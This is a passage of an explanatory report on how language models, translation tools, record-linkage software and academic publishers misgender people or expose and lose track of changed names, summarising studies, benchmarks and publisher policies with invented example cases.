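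Individual outputs show that systems also use other clues. One text had Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", so the assumption that a husband has a wife apparently outweighed a man's name. Another text said of a Mr Jackson that "they seem fine", and Gemini wrote about a family, the Jacksons, instead.

The texts in *ProText* never pair a man's name with "she" or a woman's name with "he". Kotek and colleagues excluded these pairings because the writers found them confusing. The figure of under 5% is therefore weak evidence about cases such as a woman named Marcus.

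*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in the words of a passage in varying order rather than from left to right. The researchers placed the declared pronoun where the model was most likely to put a pronoun, then let it fill in the rest. Misgendering in the remaining pronouns fell by 37 percentage points for "xe" in LLaDA and by 35 in Dream. It also fell for "he" and "they" in both models, but for "she" it was unchanged in LLaDA and rose from 1.8% to 3.7% in Dream. One correct pronoun early in a passage seems to make the later ones more accurate, at least for people whose pronouns the model often gets wrong.

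The models in these studies are all at least a year older than the best current ones, which may well do better. The result for "he" with a woman's name most needs repeating, with separate counts for each wrong answer.

### Names that could go either way

A model could avoid some mistakes by recognising when a name gives too little information. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding a third category, "neutral", to the usual male and female, using birth records from the United States, France and Alberta, Canada. A name counted as neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the babies with it were girls and at least 10% were boys, and as male or female if at least 85% were of that sex. As written, these rules overlap, since a name that is 88% male meets both.

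They drew equal numbers of male, female and neutral names and asked each model to classify them. These are the US results when the model saw only the name:

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6% | 96.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.6% | 85.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 99.7% |
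| BERT, trained on these records | 84.5% | 89.3% | 90.6% |

Llama 2 scored 99.7% on neutral names only because it labeled almost every name neutral. BERT, a much smaller and older model, did well on all three categories after training on the same kind of records, so models can learn the distinction. Some of BERT's success may come from names that appeared in both its training set and the test set, under different years.

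A name's gender category can also change over time. In the US records, Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016, so a model cannot determine the expected label from the name alone. You et al. therefore tried adding the birth year, but this made most of the chat models worse at identifying neutral names. Claude 3 Haiku's score on them fell from 30.0% to 7.0%.

Apart from BERT, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and You and colleagues intend such labels for groups, not individuals. Their result still helps to explain the behaviour Kotek and colleagues saw, because a model that classifies Leslie as simply female would probably use "she" when the text gives no pronoun.

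### Why two tests of the same model disagree

Researchers measure misgendering in two main ways. A probability-based test checks which pronoun the model finds most probable in a sentence with a blank. A generation-based test checks which pronouns the model uses when it writes freely. Subramonian and colleagues converted three existing test sets, including MISGENDERED, to run both kinds of test on the same items. Across six openly available models, the two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of items with "xe".

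A model can pass one pronoun test and fail another. Suppose that after "Marcus's pronouns are she/her. Marcus was very stoic.", a model gives "She" a 30% chance of coming next, "He" 25%, and all other words, including "Marcus", 45%. The model passes the probability test, which compares only the pronouns, because "She" is more likely than "He". But if it writes freely, choosing each word according to its probability, it starts with "He" one time in four and fails. If "He" were more likely than "She", the model would fail the first test but might pass the second by repeating "Marcus" and using no pronoun.

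Two tests can agree on about 80% of items largely by chance. If a model passes each test 90% of the time for unrelated reasons, the tests agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also used a correlation measure that allows for chance, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. It was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun on MISGENDERED, and between 0.40 and 0.76 on TANGO, the test set from *I'm fully who I am*. The blanks for TANGO came from sentences the models had written themselves, whereas MISGENDERED uses sentences that a model would be unlikely to write.

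The usual automatic check of free text looks only at the first pronoun, which may refer to somebody else, and it misses any wrong pronoun further on. Two of the researchers read 2,400 outputs by hand and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name. Some models added other gendered words, such as calling Elizabeth a girl when the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his. This happened much more often with named people than with people identified by occupation, so the names probably prompted it.

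Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a system in the way people will use it. By that standard, the high scores of GPT-4o and Claude on fill-in-the-blank items are weak evidence of which pronouns they would use in a hospital letter or a news summary. The rewritten texts in *ProText* are better evidence.

### When the grammar demands a gender

The English sentence "Taylor is an engineer" doesn't give Taylor's gender. German normally needs the masculine *Ingenieur* or the feminine *Ingenieurin*, and the inclusive form *Ingenieur\*in* is less common. In French, "Marcus is happy" can use *content* or *contente*. The translator has to choose an ending, and the name may be the only clue to the person's gender.

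Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, examined how often this problem appears in the training data of translation systems. They searched film subtitles and European Parliament proceedings for English sentences that contained a likely name and had gendered words in the German, French or Spanish translation. More than 80% of these sentences had no "he" or "she" in the English. The researchers checked samples of that group by hand and found that the gendered words referred to the named person in fewer than a third. In "That was your father, Finn", for example, Finn could be the father or the person being spoken to.

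A system trained on such pairs can learn to link a name with an ending from sentences where the two are unrelated. In the French subtitles, masculine words appeared with "John" 2.2 times as often as feminine ones. The search for names was rough. In the parliamentary text it found mostly names of countries or organisations, but in the subtitles it found mostly names of people.

Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn argued in 2022 that a translation system should use a name as a guide to gender when the sentence gives no other clue. Saunders and Olsen disagree because people of different genders can share a name. The actor Taylor Lautner and his wife, for example, have the same first name and surname. Saunders and Olsen would rather have the system offer several translations or let the user choose.

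Even when a text states someone's pronoun, a translation system may not take it into account. When Saunders and Olsen wrote, most systems translated one sentence at a time. If one sentence says that Marcus uses "she" and the next says that Marcus is an engineer, such a system translates the second without using the first.

A wrongly gendered noun may lead to a wrong pronoun. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested seven models on German sentences about people in various occupations. When the article and noun were masculine or feminine, the models chose the matching pronoun almost every time, even without an earlier pronoun to copy. A translation that calls a woman named Marcus an *Ingenieur* (the masculine word for "engineer") will therefore probably call her *er* ("he") in the next sentence.

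The same models almost never produced the German neopronouns *xier* and *en* unless the text had already used them. They could repeat them once it had, but accuracy fell for all pronouns when the text mentioned other people. Across passages with up to five sentences about someone else, accuracy averaged 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie* ("she"), 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. In 57% to 95% of the errors, depending on the model and passage length, the model used the other person's pronoun. Mewes and colleagues also cite a 2026 test in English in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did barely better than chance when several people were involved. Stating a person's pronoun therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using it in a long text, even if the name causes no trouble.

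### Learning pronouns one person at a time

People learn that a friend uses "they" by hearing it and being told, and they remember it as a fact about that friend. Jacobs and Grobol (2025), in *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*, propose a similar statistical model. In their model, each speaker has general expectations about pronouns, called a prior, and separate expectations for each person they know, which change as the speaker hears people refer to that person. A person can have several pronouns, and the model can add pronouns that are new to the speaker.

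A simplified version, based on the kind of process that Jacobs and Grobol build on, fits in one line:

P(pronoun) = (α × general share + times heard for this person) ÷ (α + all pronouns heard for this person)

Here α measures how firmly a speaker holds to the general expectations. Suppose a speaker's general share for "they" is 4%, and every pronoun the speaker hears for Marcus is "they". The probability that the speaker uses "they" for Marcus is then:

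| Speaker | After hearing it once | After hearing it ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible (α = 1) | 52% | 91% |
| Rigid (α = 20) | 9% | 36% |

A speaker with rigid expectations keeps getting Marcus's pronoun wrong without any ill will. Jacobs and Grobol argue that how rigid these expectations are depends partly on experience: someone with many friends who use "they" or neopronouns will have more open expectations. In their account, speakers can also revise their expectations after a correction, without hearing the pronoun many more times.

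The name Marcus plays no part in the simplified version. Jacobs and Grobol exclude appearance and similar characteristics from their full model too, but concede that names probably influence the pronouns people choose in practice. That influence could be part of people's general expectations, so the model allows them to ignore the name but does not require it.

The proposal is attractive in practice because a developer can choose a small α, whereas a person's habits are hard to change. But the paper reports no experiment and does not show how to connect such a record of individuals to a large language model, which stores its associations in billions of learned numbers.

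### The objection that the guess is usually right

Van Buskirk and colleagues' classifier matched existing labels for about 99% of people with common, strongly gendered names, which supports guessing in those cases. A translation system that treats every Marcus as masculine will seldom be wrong, and one that asks about each name will annoy nearly everyone. Avoiding gendered pronouns also has drawbacks. Repeating names makes prose clumsy, and Kotek and colleagues note that using "they" for someone who has stated a gendered pronoun can be misgendering.

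This defence applies only when nothing but the name is known. Suppose that of 100,000 people named Marcus, 1,000 use "she" and the rest use "he", and that a database records the wrong one of these pronouns for one person in a thousand. It will list "she" for 999 of the people who use "she" and, by mistake, for 99 of the people who use "he". For these 1,098 people, the recorded pronoun is right 91% of the time and a guess from the name is right 9% of the time. When a person's declared pronoun contradicts their name, the declaration is therefore far better evidence than the name, even for a system designed only for accuracy, without regard to people's right to say how others should refer to them.

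The average also doesn't show that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. A system that is wrong about 1% of people named Marcus is wrong about those people in every letter and summary. For Marcus Hale, its error rate is close to 100% unless it gives her declaration more weight than her name.

Wang and colleagues want to use the name only when there is no other marker of gender, and Saunders and Olsen agree that a stated gender should settle the matter. They differ over sentences like "Taylor is an engineer", where the choice depends on how much a wrong ending matters and how easily someone can correct it. For example, a guess is tolerable to a tourist reading a menu review but would be hard to defend in Taylor's medical file.

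## Old names in databases and language models

If all of a patient's records carry the same identity number, hospital staff can find them by searching for that number. Many databases share no such number, so they identify people mainly by name. Record linkage is the task of deciding which records describe the same person when no common number exists. Loss of linkage is the failure to connect records made under someone's old and new names.

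### Two records of one patient

Nadia Brandt, the invented patient whose file used to be under the name Tobias, registers at a hospital in another town. Her old hospital has a record for Tobias Brandt with the same date of birth. Linkage software has to determine whether the two records belong to the same person.

It first compares the names letter by letter. A common measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-letter changes (adding, removing or replacing a letter) that turns one name into the other. A similarity score follows from it:

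Similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

A clerk who types "Nadja" for "Nadia" changes one letter in five, so the similarity is 0.8. Turning "Tobias" into "Nadia" takes four changes in six letters, so the similarity is 0.33. Software that treats names as a match at 0.8 or above will therefore match the misspelling but not the new name.

Another common measure, Jaro–Winkler, gives extra weight to the opening letters. Daniel and Danielle score 0.75 by the first measure and 0.95 by Jaro–Winkler. About half of the people in Obasi and colleagues' survey who had changed their names took a variant of their birth name, so the choice of measure could determine whether some of their records stay linked.

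The software then weighs the names together with other fields. In probabilistic linkage, each field adds or subtracts points:

Points if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

Points if the field differs = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Here m is the probability that two records of the same person agree on the field, and u is the probability that records of two different people do. If m is 0.95 and u is 0.01 for first names, agreement earns about 7 points and a difference costs about 4. Plausible invented values for the other fields give these points:

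| Field | Agrees | Differs |
|---|---|---|
| First name | +7 | −4 |
| Surname | +8 | −4 |
| Date of birth | +14 | −6 |
| Sex | +1 | −6 |
| Postcode | +9 | −2 |

In a database of a million people, a randomly chosen record has about a one-in-2²⁰ chance of being Nadia's, so a pair needs 20 points to be as likely a match as not. With 20 as the threshold, the software would treat some invented pairs like this:

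| Pair of records | Total | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia Brandt and "Nadja" Brandt, after a move | 28 | Yes |
| Tobias and Nadia Brandt, same address | 21 | Yes |
| Tobias and Nadia Brandt, after a move | 10 | No |
| Priya Shah and Priya Whitlock (her married name), same address | 27 | Yes |
| Priya Shah and Priya Whitlock, after a move | 16 | No |
| Tobias Brandt and a twin sister, same address | 21 | Yes, wrongly |

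After her move, Nadia's two records score 10, which puts the odds at about a thousand to one against their belonging to the same person. Her first name and sex marker changed for one reason, but the calculation counts them as two pieces of evidence against a match. The values of m also come from a population in which most people keep their names. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because before her move Nadia scores exactly the same as a twin sister would, so any threshold that links one links the other.

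Priya's records split for a similar reason, because people often move house around the time they marry. Women who take a husband's surname have had this problem for as long as offices have filed records by surname.

The new hospital may therefore not see that Tobias Brandt was allergic to penicillin. Researchers who use linked records would count one person as two patients, each with part of the medical history. This error would especially affect studies of trans people's health before and after transition, because they need the links that are most likely to fail.

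### What linkage studies have measured

Few studies measure how often a name change breaks the link between a person's records. The closest recent evidence is about ethnicity. In *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) simulated errors in 8.7 million North Carolina voter records, in one scenario adding more errors to the records of minority groups. They set each linkage method to miss 20% of true matches overall and compared the groups. With conventional scoring, White voters always had the fewest missed matches, and Black, Asian and Hispanic voters had more when the errors followed each group's patterns.

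Giving more weight to agreement on a rare surname narrowed but did not close these gaps. A third method, which also compared general features of first names, produced the most equal results in the most realistic scenario but modestly increased false matches.

Lam and colleagues simulated damaged names, whereas Nadia replaced her first name. The extra weight on rare surnames could still help her because she kept the surname Brandt. It wouldn't help people who also change their surname, as many of the trans-masculine renamers in Obasi and colleagues' survey had done.

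### The alias that gives the old name away

The usual remedy is to join the records by hand and keep the old name as an alias, so that Nadia's file reads "Brandt, Nadia (formerly Tobias)". Staff can then see her allergy again, but every receptionist who opens the file can also tell that she is trans. Hospitals can limit who sees the alias, or match records by a persistent identifier instead of a name. But a hidden alias can become visible when one system exports the file to another that has no hidden field.

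Both failures, using the old name and losing the connection to the new one, also occur in language models. A participant in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, described them as "two sides of the same coin".

### Why a language model repeats an old name

Ines Calder, an invented musician, recorded for fifteen years under a former name and changed it in 2025. Suppose a model's training text has 20,000 documents that use her old name, mostly reviews, interviews and track listings, and 400 that use the new one. If someone asks who recorded her best-known album, the model will probably give the old name, because 98% of the documents use it.

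If someone asks instead what Ines Calder has recorded, the model may reply that it has no information or make something up, because only the few documents that give both names connect her to her albums. This is another case of loss of linkage, but a language model has no records that could be merged to fix it.

A database administrator can correct Nadia's name in one field, but what a language model learned about Ines is spread over billions of numbers. When a magazine corrects its website, the next reader sees the new name, but a model already trained on the old page does not change. Its successor will train on newer text, and probably also on old copies of the page and on books and old bylines that nobody will correct.

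Developers can reduce the problem by letting a model search the web before it answers, although the search may also return old articles. A user can also state the new name in the conversation. Models follow facts in the prompt quite well, as the high scores for declared pronouns in the tests by Tang and colleagues suggest. Neither approach helps Ines when a stranger asks about her in a chat without a web search. Jacobs and Grobol say a good model of reference should adapt quickly to a changed name, possibly after a single example, but ordinary training needs far more examples.

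*Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the US LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, notes that a few companies' models power thousands of applications, so a hidden error spreads to all of them. It recommends continually updating training data, mainly to keep up with changing hate speech and misinformation. New data would also help with names, but only if the text connecting the old name to the new one influences the model enough.

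### People who were never famous

A model has learned about Ines, as expected of a public figure, but models also hold facts about private people. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) describes work by researchers in Berlin and New York, who built a tool for checking what a model associates with a name and ran three studies with 458 EU residents. The models produced accurate personal information about everyday users, most of whom had little idea what a model associated with their name.

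The study makes it plausible that a model could connect Nadia's old name with her home town or her job, particularly if she used the name online for years, though the study was not about former names. European data protection authorities stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. That matters to someone like Nadia because EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It is much less clear how a company would correct one person's name inside a trained model.

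Language models can also affect databases, since developers now use them to repair errors in tables. In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), researchers replaced the names in a table about hospitals with made-up syllables and asked models to fix the damaged entries. They scored the repairs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses errors or makes wrong corrections. Replacing the names lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 0.88 to 0.16 on the columns that identify each hospital. The model still often detected wrong entries, with a detection F1 of 0.73, and its repair score on other columns stayed above 0.9.

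The models had apparently been relying on memorized names. A model that repairs a staff list in the same way might change an unfamiliar new name back into a familiar old one. Nobody has shown this happening with people's names, but a test would need little more than an invented staff list and a few invented celebrities.

### How often models deadname people

There is no reliable figure for how often language models deadname people. The only direct test found for this report is in garak, an open-source program that checks language models for weaknesses. The test has six prompts about three trans public figures. The program searches each answer for the person's former name and counts a failure if the name appears. By comparison, the MISGENDERED benchmark for pronouns has more than 3.8 million items.

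The test has other faults besides its small size. Two of the six prompts already contain the old name, and one of those tells the model not to mention the new one, so that prompt partly measures whether the model obeys a hostile instruction. An answer fails if it quotes the old name, even to explain why that name is wrong. A search for a first name can also match a relative or colleague who shares it.

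In February 2026 AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures, recorded that Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 had passed three of the six prompts. It did not record which three, so the model could have given a former name in response to as few as one or as many as three of the four prompts that did not contain one. The model has newer successors, and six answers would be too few to show much about it anyway.

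Related studies measure other things. *MisgenderMender* (2024) had annotators label text for misgendering, including model-written text about trans and non-binary public figures. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, put 168 questions about trans people to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and found at least one legal or medical term in 94% of the 504 answers. Some of the questions were about policy and health care, where such terms are hard to avoid. The finding still fits the view that models repeat the way existing text describes trans people, and would likewise repeat the names it uses for them.

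### A taxonomy of harms

The remaining evidence comes from people's own accounts. Ungless and colleagues set out to list the ways language models could harm trans and non-binary people in the United States. They first tried out ChatGPT and Gemini, read a trans discussion forum and searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They then ran a survey, with 110 people completing the first part, and held five workshops with 20 experts from the community.

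The resulting taxonomy has five categories of harm: representational, interpersonal, quality of service, social system and allocative (the loss of jobs, services or money). Changed names appear in two of them. The taxonomy lists "normalising" the deadnaming of real people or fictional characters as an interpersonal harm, under risks to mental wellbeing. It lists failure to handle changed names and pronouns as a social-system harm, under misinformation. One expert linked the two harms, arguing that people who read a deadname do not learn that the person has transitioned. Another warned that people could lose a promotion, a job or their safety if a model outs them in this way.

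The researchers themselves found one form of deadnaming. When they asked for creative writing, the chatbots sometimes introduced an invented trans character by her name and immediately added her old name. This exposes no real person, but if a model does it regularly, its readers learn that a trans person's old name is a normal part of an introduction. Ungless and colleagues distinguish harms visible in a single answer from those that appear only across many, and invented deadnames seem to belong mostly to the second kind. Their survey respondents also wanted less attention to transition in general. Of 104 respondents, 59 thought it should be the explicit focus of a story less than half the time, and only five thought more than half.

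The taxonomy records which harms people fear and why, but not how often those harms occur. Only 31 of the survey respondents had seen a language model's answer on a trans or non-binary topic, so many of the harms they described were hypothetical. Ungless and colleagues later tested five models with 972 creative prompts, but the results they summarise cover things such as refusals and negative portrayals and include no rate for deadnaming. The four priorities they drew from the experts' votes don't include deadnaming by name, though one is preventing misinformation, and one expert classed deadnaming as misinformation.

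### Facebook's real names

Old names also persist because organisations have rules that keep them. Facebook required people to use their real name, which it defined as the one on a credit card, driving licence or student ID. A trans person who had not changed those documents could therefore break the rule by using the name everyone called them.

Facebook enforced the rule partly with software that looked for implausible names and partly through reports from other users. In 2014 somebody reported many drag performers, and Facebook suspended their accounts. Trans users, including a former employee who had worked on the site's gender options, also lost their accounts. So did Native Americans whose surnames were ordinary English words, and a Japanese woman named Yoda. One Oglala man got his account back after sending in documents, but with half of his surname missing.

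A Facebook executive apologised in October 2014, and in December 2015 the company changed the process. People who reported a name had to give details, and people whose names were questioned could tick a box to say that they were, for instance, transgender or a victim of stalking. A trans woman could use this option to keep her old name from her friends, but it meant outing herself to Facebook. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the process made the most vulnerable users disclose intimate facts.

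### IMDb's birth names

IMDb, the film database, published actors' birth names alongside their current ones. In 2019 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and LGBTQ groups criticised its refusal to remove them. IMDb then agreed to delete a birth name if it was not "broadly publicly known". Credits for work done under an earlier name could still show that name in brackets after the current one. A GLAAD spokesman called the new policy an imperfect step in the right direction.

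The test is partly circular, because listing a name in one of the world's most visited film databases makes it more widely known. The test also gives the least protection to actors who worked longest before they transitioned. Old credits can also be updated instead of bracketed. Netflix began updating the credits of the actor Elliot Page's earlier work on the day he came out as a trans man in December 2020.

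### Wikipedia's test

Under the English Wikipedia's style manual, editors should leave out a living trans or non-binary person's former name unless the person was already notable under it, meaning they had enough coverage to deserve an article. This applies even if reliable sources have printed the name. If Nadia Brandt became a famous novelist tomorrow, her article would not mention the name Tobias. The article on Ines Calder could give her old name in its opening sentence because she was already notable under it.

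In 2013, Wikipedia editors quickly renamed the article about Chelsea Manning after she came out, and a long dispute followed. The site's Arbitration Committee, which settles conflicts between editors, sanctioned some editors for transphobic remarks and others for accusing colleagues of transphobia.

### Public interest and privacy

The argument for keeping Ines's old name is that people need it to identify her in older material. Someone who owns her early records may not know that Ines Calder made them, and a historian who finds only the old name in a concert programme needs to find out whose it was. For politicians and others with power, accountability is another reason. In January 2024 Ohio disqualified a transgender candidate because she had not disclosed her birth name. The argument for such a requirement is that voters should be able to look up a candidate's past.

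The reply is that most of these needs require a connection between the names, which is possible without printing the old one. A search for Ines's old name can lead to her page without the page displaying it. This works best when the old name is already famous. For someone like Nadia, the connection itself is secret, and a search that leads from Tobias to Nadia outs her just as stating the connection would.

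Fame weakens the privacy argument for Ines, since few people would learn anything new from seeing her old name, but it does not remove the hurt. Philosophy News' *Deadnames and the philosophy of language* observes that a deadname can sting as much when it comes from ignorance or habit as when it comes from hostility. If that is right, a database or language model can hurt Ines by using the name even though it has no attitude towards her.

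The public-interest argument is therefore sound only for people who were notable under an earlier name, and only for connecting their earlier work to them. It doesn't justify a chatbot mentioning Ines's old name when someone asks about her next concert, or ever revealing Nadia's. Wikipedia's rule fits these limits fairly well because editors can decide about each article. A model trained on Wikipedia gets the old name without the rule, so its developers have to supply one, for example by having the model give a former name only when the user cannot identify the person or their work without it.

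## Name changes in academic publishing and citations

A researcher's career depends on their publications. Suppose a computer scientist named Mara Feldkamp published 20 papers as Martin Feldkamp before her transition. She can list them on her CV and out herself to every hiring committee, or leave them off and lose credit for the work. Even if every journal updates her papers, her old name will remain in the reference lists of other papers that already cite them.

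### How publishers came to allow changes

Before 2017, no major academic publisher had a formal policy on changing an author's name after publication, according to Pranav and colleagues, so authors negotiated with editors case by case. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, tended to favour leaving papers unchanged. In 2013, a journal brought a COPE forum a request from an author who had given no convincing reason for the change, and 15 people said they would not change the name while 10 said they would. COPE's *Author name changes working group* records that journals later used this case to turn down trans authors, until COPE added a note telling them to stop. COPE had also supported a journal that refused a transgender author's request, but it later acknowledged that its advice had missed how sensitive the matter was, as Puebla reports in *Summary of issue of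 concern raised to the Facilitation and Integrity subcommittee*.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that publishes much of the research in computer science, was the first major publisher to adopt a policy on name changes. An earlier attempt in 2017 and 2018 collapsed after a senior ACM member harassed the person leading it. In September 2019 a new group, mostly trans scholars, drafted a proposal over a weekend, and ACM rejected all of it. ACM's side suggested collecting and keeping copies of authors' driving licences. The two sides reached a compromise, which ACM's publications board approved on 21 November 2019.

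The ACM (2019) policy lets authors keep their old and new names separate, link them so that a search for either finds all the papers, or replace the old name in their ACM papers. Linking would reconnect Mara's papers, but anyone who searched for Martin would find Mara. If she chose replacement, ACM would post corrected papers and keep the originals out of public view, releasing them only for good cause, such as a subpoena.

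The published policy requires other people's consent only when ACM corrects papers that cite the author. Scholars involved in the negotiations told Pranav and colleagues that ACM also required signed letters from co-authors before it changed an author's own papers. The changes were also slow. Five months after the vote, ACM was still working out the steps, according to its newsletter *The Blue Diamond* (2020). Contract staff then edited PDFs one at a time, finishing each author's papers before starting on the next author's. The first applicant waited 48 hours, the third six or seven months, and the fifth about nine months. Pranav and colleagues classify this first policy as unsuccessful and the revised 2021 version as successful.

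Theresa Jean Tanenbaum, a trans researcher in human–computer interaction who helped write ACM's policy, had meanwhile asked 16 publishers to update 87 publications. Some agreed readily, while others refused or never replied, reports Hauck, in *Inclusive Author Name Change Policies*. (PinkNews' *A trans academic asked her publishers to change her name* has all of them refusing.)

Other publishers soon followed ACM. The American Chemical Society announced its policy in 2020 after trans scientists called for one (Treanor, 2020, *Why ACS Publications is Now Letting Authors Change the Name*). For one author, it corrected 106 papers going back to 1971. In 2021, Elsevier adopted a policy for more than 2,500 journals (Physics World, *Scientific-journal publishers announce trans-inclusive name-change policies*). The journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* refused a name-change request that year, and more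 than 900 astronomers signed an open letter in protest. The journal changed its policy in June (Physics Today, 2021, *Publishers facilitate name changes on past papers*). By 2022, more than 50 publishers had adopted or announced policies, but several large AI conferences still had none in January 2026.

### Five principles

In 2021 Tanenbaum and six co-authors set out what a good policy would do in COPE's *High level principles for name changes in publishing*:

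1. Accessibility: authors get a change on request, without legal documents.
2. Comprehensiveness: the publisher removes the old name from everything it maintains, including web addresses, search results and other authors' reference lists.
3. Invisibility: the publisher issues no public notice and never shows the two names side by side.
4. Expediency and simplicity: the publisher acts quickly and gives authors one place to ask.
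5. Recurrence and maintenance: the publisher regularly looks for new appearances of the old name and corrects them.

Under the first principle, publishers should not require legal proof of a name change, because some countries do not let trans people change their names, or allow it only after surgery. Some publishers still ask for documents. Tanenbaum and her co-authors concede that the second and fifth principles are hard to meet, and for comprehensiveness they accept a good-faith attempt.

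Keeping a name change private conflicts with spreading the new name. Journals normally announce a change with a correction notice, which in Mara's case would tell every reader that she is trans. Without a notice, an indexing service that copied her old record gets no signal to update it. The co-authors ask for new systems that could pass such updates on discreetly.

In April 2021, NISO, the US body that sets standards for publishing and libraries, approved a project to recommend ways of handling author name changes (NISO, 2021). Five years later, NISO still listed the project as new and asked for volunteers in its *Working Group Connection, April 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, publishers send out corrected records with no guarantee that indexing services will adopt them. *Standardizing author name changes in academic publishing* (Zhu, 2025) reports that only 30% of the indexing services that work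 with IEEE, a large engineering publisher, have a formal policy on name changes.

### The historical record

Publishers who turned Tanenbaum down often appealed to what Hauck's report calls the "sanctity of the historic record". A published article is evidence of who claimed what, and when, and readers have reason to worry if publishers can alter it quietly. The publishers' international association says that articles should stay unaltered as far as possible. Lazet and Watson discuss this rule in a 2022 editorial for *College & Research Libraries* and quote the editors of the *Chicago Manual of Style*, who objected that changing a name in a citation misrepresents a work's publishing history and makes the work harder to find.

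Tanenbaum replies in Advanced Science News' *Anonymous name change policies for a more inclusive publishing world* that a name change alters the credit but not the scientific content. An executive editor at the American Physical Society told Physics Today that she agreed. ACM's board had worried about proving in court that nobody had altered a paper's content, and the private copy of the original addresses that concern. Lazet and Watson add that archivists already withhold names to protect people, and that authors have long published under pseudonyms. Refusing name changes also damages the record, because some trans authors abandon their earlier papers, which are then no longer linked to the person who did the work.

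The objection is right about one loss, because the name a paper was first published under is a historical fact. A historian studying whether reviewers in 2010 favoured men would want to know that they saw "Martin Feldkamp". The private copy preserves that name, but the historian would have to request it and, under ACM's rule, have good cause. The worry about finding a paper is weaker, since searching for its title works whatever name it carries.

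Publishers at the meeting Hauck describes also raised the possibility of abuse, such as an author changing the name on a retracted paper. Tanenbaum and her co-authors answer that no evidence or precedent supports such fears. A publisher could also change the name on the retraction notice, so that the retraction would appear under the author's new name too.

The style guides that Lazet and Watson compare disagree about how to cite a trans author who has changed names. The Modern Language Association's 2021 guidance is to list the author's works under their current name, whatever name the source shows. The Chicago editors advised asking the author and, failing that, using the old name. Two writers following different guides could therefore cite the same paper by Mara under different names.

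### Other people's reference lists

Suppose Mara has written 20 papers, and other papers have cited each one 50 times. Correcting her name on her own papers still leaves her old name in 1,000 reference entries. This is why Tanenbaum (2021), in *Publishers*, called the new policies a drop in the bucket.

She gives several reasons why publishers hesitate to go further. A PDF has a fixed page layout, so a longer or shorter name can disrupt it or make the file less accessible. Some publishers do not want to change a paper without its authors' knowledge. Finding every entry also takes a lot of work, especially for publishers that do not track citations between their own papers.

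ACM corrects a citing paper only if its contact author consents in writing. Mara might need the consent of hundreds of strangers, and each request would tell another person that she had changed her name. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which hosts most research on language technology in its online Anthology, edits an author's own PDFs discreetly. ACL states in its policy that it is not set up to change the references in other papers.

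### What researchers experienced

Pranav and colleagues surveyed 36 researchers in late 2025 and interviewed 11. Most respondents were trans, and the team reached many of them through academic networks and Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ researchers. Several members of the team have changed their own names or campaigned for name change policies. The team presents the survey as a source of themes, not a basis for estimating how common each experience is.

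Only four respondents said that publishers had completely removed their old name, and about ten reported partial updates. The paper describes the four complete removals as 11.1% of those who had attempted a change, but 11.1% is their share of all 36 respondents, so the success rate among those who asked a publisher must be higher. Of the 22 respondents who tracked their citations, 18 were still cited under an old name.

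The interviewees recalled very different waiting times:

| Service | People reporting | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReview | 1 | 5 to 7 days |
| ACL Anthology | 2 | 2 weeks |
| CVPR, an IEEE conference | 1 | 2 weeks |
| arXiv | 1 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Elsevier journals | 1 | 6 to 9 months |
| ACM Digital Library | 4 | 6 to 9 months |
| PLOS One | 1 | Over 2 years |
| Google Scholar | 13 | Over a year, unresolved |

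Most rows rely on one person's memory, and the ACM row probably includes people who were in the 2019 and 2020 queue, so the table is a poor guide to how fast each publisher works now. The Google Scholar figure comes from the survey. Sci-Hub, a website that distributes papers without publishers' permission, replaced files immediately for people who asked.

Twelve respondents reported stress or anxiety, 11 had citation counts split between names, and 10 had been outed. Eight reported no effects. One interviewee found only five of her publications under her correct name in Scopus, a database that hiring committees consult, and correcting the rest took several months. Another said she lost track of her requests because she was not forming memories of dealing with publishers.

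Partial updates can be dangerous. Papers list an author's university, so if a publisher corrects the web page but leaves the old name in the PDF, a hostile reader learns both that the author is trans and where she works. Two interviewees described cases in which trans researchers suffered violence after academic records outed them.

Half of the survey respondents did not know whether publishers in their field had a name-change policy. Several interviewees who weren't trans had learned only through trans colleagues or their campaign that they could change their names.

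### Google Scholar

Many researchers never see a publisher's corrected record, because they look papers up on Google Scholar, the main source of citations for 22 of the 36 respondents. The search engine collects papers automatically from publishers, university websites and personal pages. If Mara's publisher replaces a PDF but a former co-author keeps the old one online, Google Scholar may list both. A researcher who copies a citation from the old version puts Mara's former name into a new paper, where others may copy it.

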